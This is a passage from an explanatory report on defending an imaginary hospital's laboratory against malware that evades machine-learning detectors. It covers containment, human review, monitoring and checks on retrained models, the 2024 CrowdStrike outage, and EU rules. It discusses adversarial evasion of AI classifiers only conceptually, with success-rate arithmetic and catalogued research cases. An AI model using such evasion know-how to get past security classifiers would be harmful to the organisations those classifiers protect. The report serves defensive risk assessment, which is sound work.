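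An attacker can also try several altered versions of the malware on the hospital itself. If each version has an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But on average the detector would block four of the five. Staff who treat those alarms as signs of a single attack have reason to search for a version that got through.

### Containment when detection fails

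Containment limits what malware can do after the detector has missed it. In the imaginary hospital, the laboratory's computers are on a separate part of the network that connects to the rest only for test orders and results. Office accounts cannot install software there or change the backups. A program that evades the detector on an office computer can still encrypt that computer's documents, but it would have to exploit another weakness to stop the laboratory.

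The hospital must also be able to recover. ETSI requires operators to create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans, and recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. The laboratory therefore needs an intact copy of the analyser's software and settings, stored where malware cannot reach it, and staff who have practised installing it.

Containment should apply to the detector too. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risks. The imaginary hospital lets the detector quarantine a program immediately on office computers, but on analyser computers the detector can raise an alarm and cannot stop the control program. This gives malware more time to act, so the hospital allows only approved programs to run on analyser computers, which is practical because they need few programs.

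### Human review

Human review can stop a false positive from disrupting the laboratory and settle cases in which the model is uncertain. It does not help when an altered program gets a confidently benign score, because no analyst receives the program.

Analysts also need enough time to review each alarm. At five minutes each, 100 alarms a day would take one analyst more than eight hours, a full shift. Nobody would be available at night, and a second wave of alarms would leave less time for each decision.

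The hospital therefore decides in advance what happens if nobody responds within ten minutes. An unknown email attachment stays blocked, since the delay usually does little harm. An alarm about the analyser's control program goes to the senior technician on duty, and the program keeps running in the meantime.

ETSI recommends producing outputs that the people responsible can easily assess. For an analyst, a record that the program opened 400 patient files in one minute and rewrote each of them is much more useful than a score of 0.93, which does not show whether the alarm is right. The record is especially useful if it also includes the program's publisher and when the program first appeared on the network.

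### Monitoring and retraining checks

Monitoring is meant to catch a gradual or sudden loss of protection. A successful evasion raises no alarm, so counting alarms is not enough. The hospital can use newer signatures and models to re-examine programs that the detector released a month earlier. If the detector blocked 32 malicious programs that month and the later check finds eight more among those released, the detection rate was at most 32/40, or 80%. The true rate may be lower, since the later check can also miss malware.

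The hospital can also look for damage, such as an account that rewrites hundreds of documents, regardless of how the detector scored the program responsible. ETSI requires operators to keep logs and recommends analysing them for unexpected behaviour, including the effects of drift or poisoned training data.

Delays need monitoring as well, because an attacker may try to overload the behavioural layer. NIST calls this kind of attack an energy-latency attack.

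Retraining checks guard against a new version of the model being weaker than the old one. Suppose an update raises detection of unaltered malware from 90% to 93%, but also raises the success rate of attacks on detected malware from 20% to 45%. Detection under attack then falls from 0.90 · 0.80 = 72% to 0.93 · 0.55 = 51%, which a vendor who tested only unaltered malware would miss.

ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. Vendors update their products too often to repeat the tests every time. A practical compromise is to test each update automatically on the hospital's own programs and a fixed set of altered malware, and to commission new attacks after each major change. The fixed set can show that an old weakness has returned, but new attacks are needed to find weaknesses introduced by the update.

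### The CrowdStrike outage

A detector update can disable a hospital's computers even if it does not weaken the model. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update for its Falcon sensor, which runs on customers' endpoints. More than eight million Windows systems entered reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists healthcare among the affected sectors.

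This was not an evasion attack. Nobody had altered a program to mislead a classifier, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations. The fault was not in a machine-learning model either. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company builds its models into each sensor release. It sends rules for recognising suspicious behaviour separately, so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code. One of these rules triggered the crash:

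1. In February 2024, a new sensor version added a template for rules about attacks that abuse communication between Windows programs. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The test rules and the first rules sent to customers accepted any value in field 21. The sensor therefore never had to read that field, and the mismatch went unnoticed.
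3. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in field 21. CrowdStrike's validation tool approved the rule because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It had no check to prevent this, so it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had several safeguards, but their failures overlapped. The automated tests, the stress test and the first releases all used rules that accepted anything in field 21, so passing all of them provided little more evidence than passing one. Counting the safeguards would have been misleading, as is multiplying the miss rates of two detectors that tend to miss the same inputs.

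CrowdStrike concluded that each rule should be released in stages. It says it now tests new rules on a small group of machines before extending them to larger groups, and withdraws a rule if problems appear. If the first group had contained 0.1% of the eight million machines, a crash there would have affected 8,000. CrowdStrike also added the missing check, began testing every field with specific values and gave customers more control over when and where updates arrive.

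The company responsible for the outage wrote this explanation itself, though it hired two outside security firms to review the sensor's code.

The imaginary hospital uses the same approach on a smaller scale. It updates a few administrative computers first, then the wards, and finally the laboratory, and never updates both of the laboratory's main control computers on the same day. The laboratory therefore receives new rules up to a day late, which increases its exposure to new malware. The hospital accepts this because few programs can run in the laboratory and it is separate from the office network.

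Staged release needs a rollback that still works after the detector has failed. A computer that crashes whenever it starts may be unable to download a repaired version. CrowdStrike reports that by 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its earlier level. A laboratory that has to report results within an hour needs recovery media on site and a way to work without computers.

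### The risk that remains

The hospital can now estimate how often an attack would stop the laboratory. Suppose ten altered malicious programs reach its office computers each year. The expected number of stoppages is

10 · (share that the product misses) · (share of those infections that reach and stop the laboratory).

| Product misses | Containment fails | Infections per year | Laboratory stoppages per year |
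|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 20% | 4 | 0.8 |

With a miss rate of 20% and a containment failure rate of 5%, the hospital would expect one stoppage in ten years. That number would double if the layers' failures overlapped completely, and quadruple if containment were four times as likely to fail.

The 5% figure needs evidence too. If testers start from an infected office computer 20 times and never reach the laboratory, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level. The hospital would need 59 exercises without a failure to support a rate below 5%. With a failure rate of 14% and a miss rate of 20%, it should plan for 0.28 stoppages a year, or about one every three and a half years.

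Containment may also fail more often against the attackers who evade the detector, because they are probably more skilled than average. A stolen administrator password could let an attacker switch off the detector and enter the laboratory's part of the network. Exercises should therefore include attacks on the detector and containment together, as with the two detection layers.

The estimate leaves out false alarms, faulty updates, and attackers with more access or money than the case assumes. Better detection does not prevent false alarms or faulty updates, and a faulty update could reach many computers at once. The managers responsible for patient safety have to decide whether the total risk is acceptable, because the harm would fall on patients as well as the computer department. If they cannot accept it, a second control route for urgent blood tests might reduce the risk more cheaply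 than another detection layer.

### What current standards ask for

The current standards help a hospital choose threats and controls, but they do not give a passing score for resistance to evasion.

The NIST guide, which NIST describes as voluntary, provides a common vocabulary and an overview of attacks and defences. It recommends adaptive tests of every defence, and cites work in which researchers broke 13 published defences this way.

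MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. NIST says it includes evasion attacks on the Cylance malware detector, a Palo Alto Networks system that detects malware communicating with its operators, and Proofpoint's email protection. NIST classes these as demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild. A hospital can use ATLAS to check its list of threats for obvious gaps. But the number of catalogued cases does not show how often attacks occur, and a technique missing from ATLAS may still be harmful.

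The ETSI standard EN 304 223 comes closest to a checklist. It covers systems that use deep neural networks and marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should".

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Review the list of threats regularly |
| Testing | Test before release and before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
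| Human oversight | Where oversight is a risk control, support it with technical measures | Make oversight possible in every system |
| Operation | Log actions by the system and its users | Analyse the logs and monitor performance over time |
| Recovery | Create, test and maintain a recovery plan | Make sure that a known good state can be restored |

The requirement in EN 304 223 to withstand adversarial attacks does not specify which attacks, the attack budget or the acceptable success rate. ETSI also acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite these controls. A vendor's statement that it follows the standard is therefore evidence of an orderly process, but the hospital still needs results from attacks on the product it intends to use.

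The standard does not appear to have a special role in EU law either. Its entry in the Estonian standards body's catalogue, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no directive or regulation.

### Which EU duties reach a malware detector

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers evasion in Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions adversarial examples among the attacks to address. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

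The article sets no minimum level of resistance to attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the article's terms as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and examines how hard this requirement is to apply given current machine-learning research. The paper is meant to inform the standards and measurement methods that would make the requirement more precise.

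Article 15 probably does not apply to antivirus software on a hospital's office computers, because it covers only high-risk systems. One way a system can qualify as high-risk is through a use listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A hospital's office network is not on this list. Even in critical infrastructure, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components under recital 55, although recitals only guide interpretation and do not impose duties. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also exclude these components.

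An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, and that product needs an outside conformity assessment. A detector that a manufacturer builds into a blood analyser could be such a component, but software that a hospital installs on office computers is not.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component, which now includes a component whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. A detector built into the analyser might meet this definition if a missed attack or a false alarm could make the analyser unsafe. Recital 55 does not settle the question because its exclusion concerns critical infrastructure.

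Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission earlier interpreted the law on radio equipment as making some cybersecurity software high-risk. The 2026 regulation may have narrowed this basis for classification, because a product no longer qualifies as high-risk if it needs outside assessment solely for risks unrelated to health and safety. That exception would not normally apply to medical devices.

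The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems classified through Annex I. As of October 2026, Article 15 therefore does not yet bind any malware detector. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

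The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, including antivirus products. Class I of the list in its Annex III, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's page *Important products with digital elements*, includes software that searches for, removes or quarantines malicious software. The definition of a product with digital elements, reproduced by Springlex (2025), includes the product's remote data processing, so it can cover a detector's cloud service as well as its endpoint software.

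These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, not the hospital. According to Bauer Group's company guide to the act, *Product Lists (Annex III & IV)*, manufacturers of products in this class need an EU type examination if they have no harmonised standards to apply. As adopted in 2024, the act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet its main product requirements from 11 December 2027.

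The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of the product itself and sets no minimum detection rate for malware. A product could receive updates securely, protect its own data and still miss half of all altered malware. A known way to evade the model might count as a vulnerability that the manufacturer must handle, but the Act's listing of antivirus software does not settle whether it does.

Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk AI system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act is treated as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of that Act. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77* page, the requirements for robustness and accuracy still apply separately. The maker of the blood analyser could not use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices already covered by the EU's medical device regulations.

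| Rule or guidance | Antivirus software on hospital computers | Detector built into a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Probably does not apply | May apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies to the manufacturer, mainly from 11 December 2027 | Does not apply to the device |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| NIST guide and MITRE ATLAS | Voluntary | Voluntary |

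None of these texts would give the imaginary hospital the evidence it needs for its claim of 75% detection. The hospital has to ask for that evidence in the purchase contract, which can require attack tests on the complete product at the hospital's own threshold. The contract can also require notice of major model changes and let the hospital control when updates reach the laboratory.
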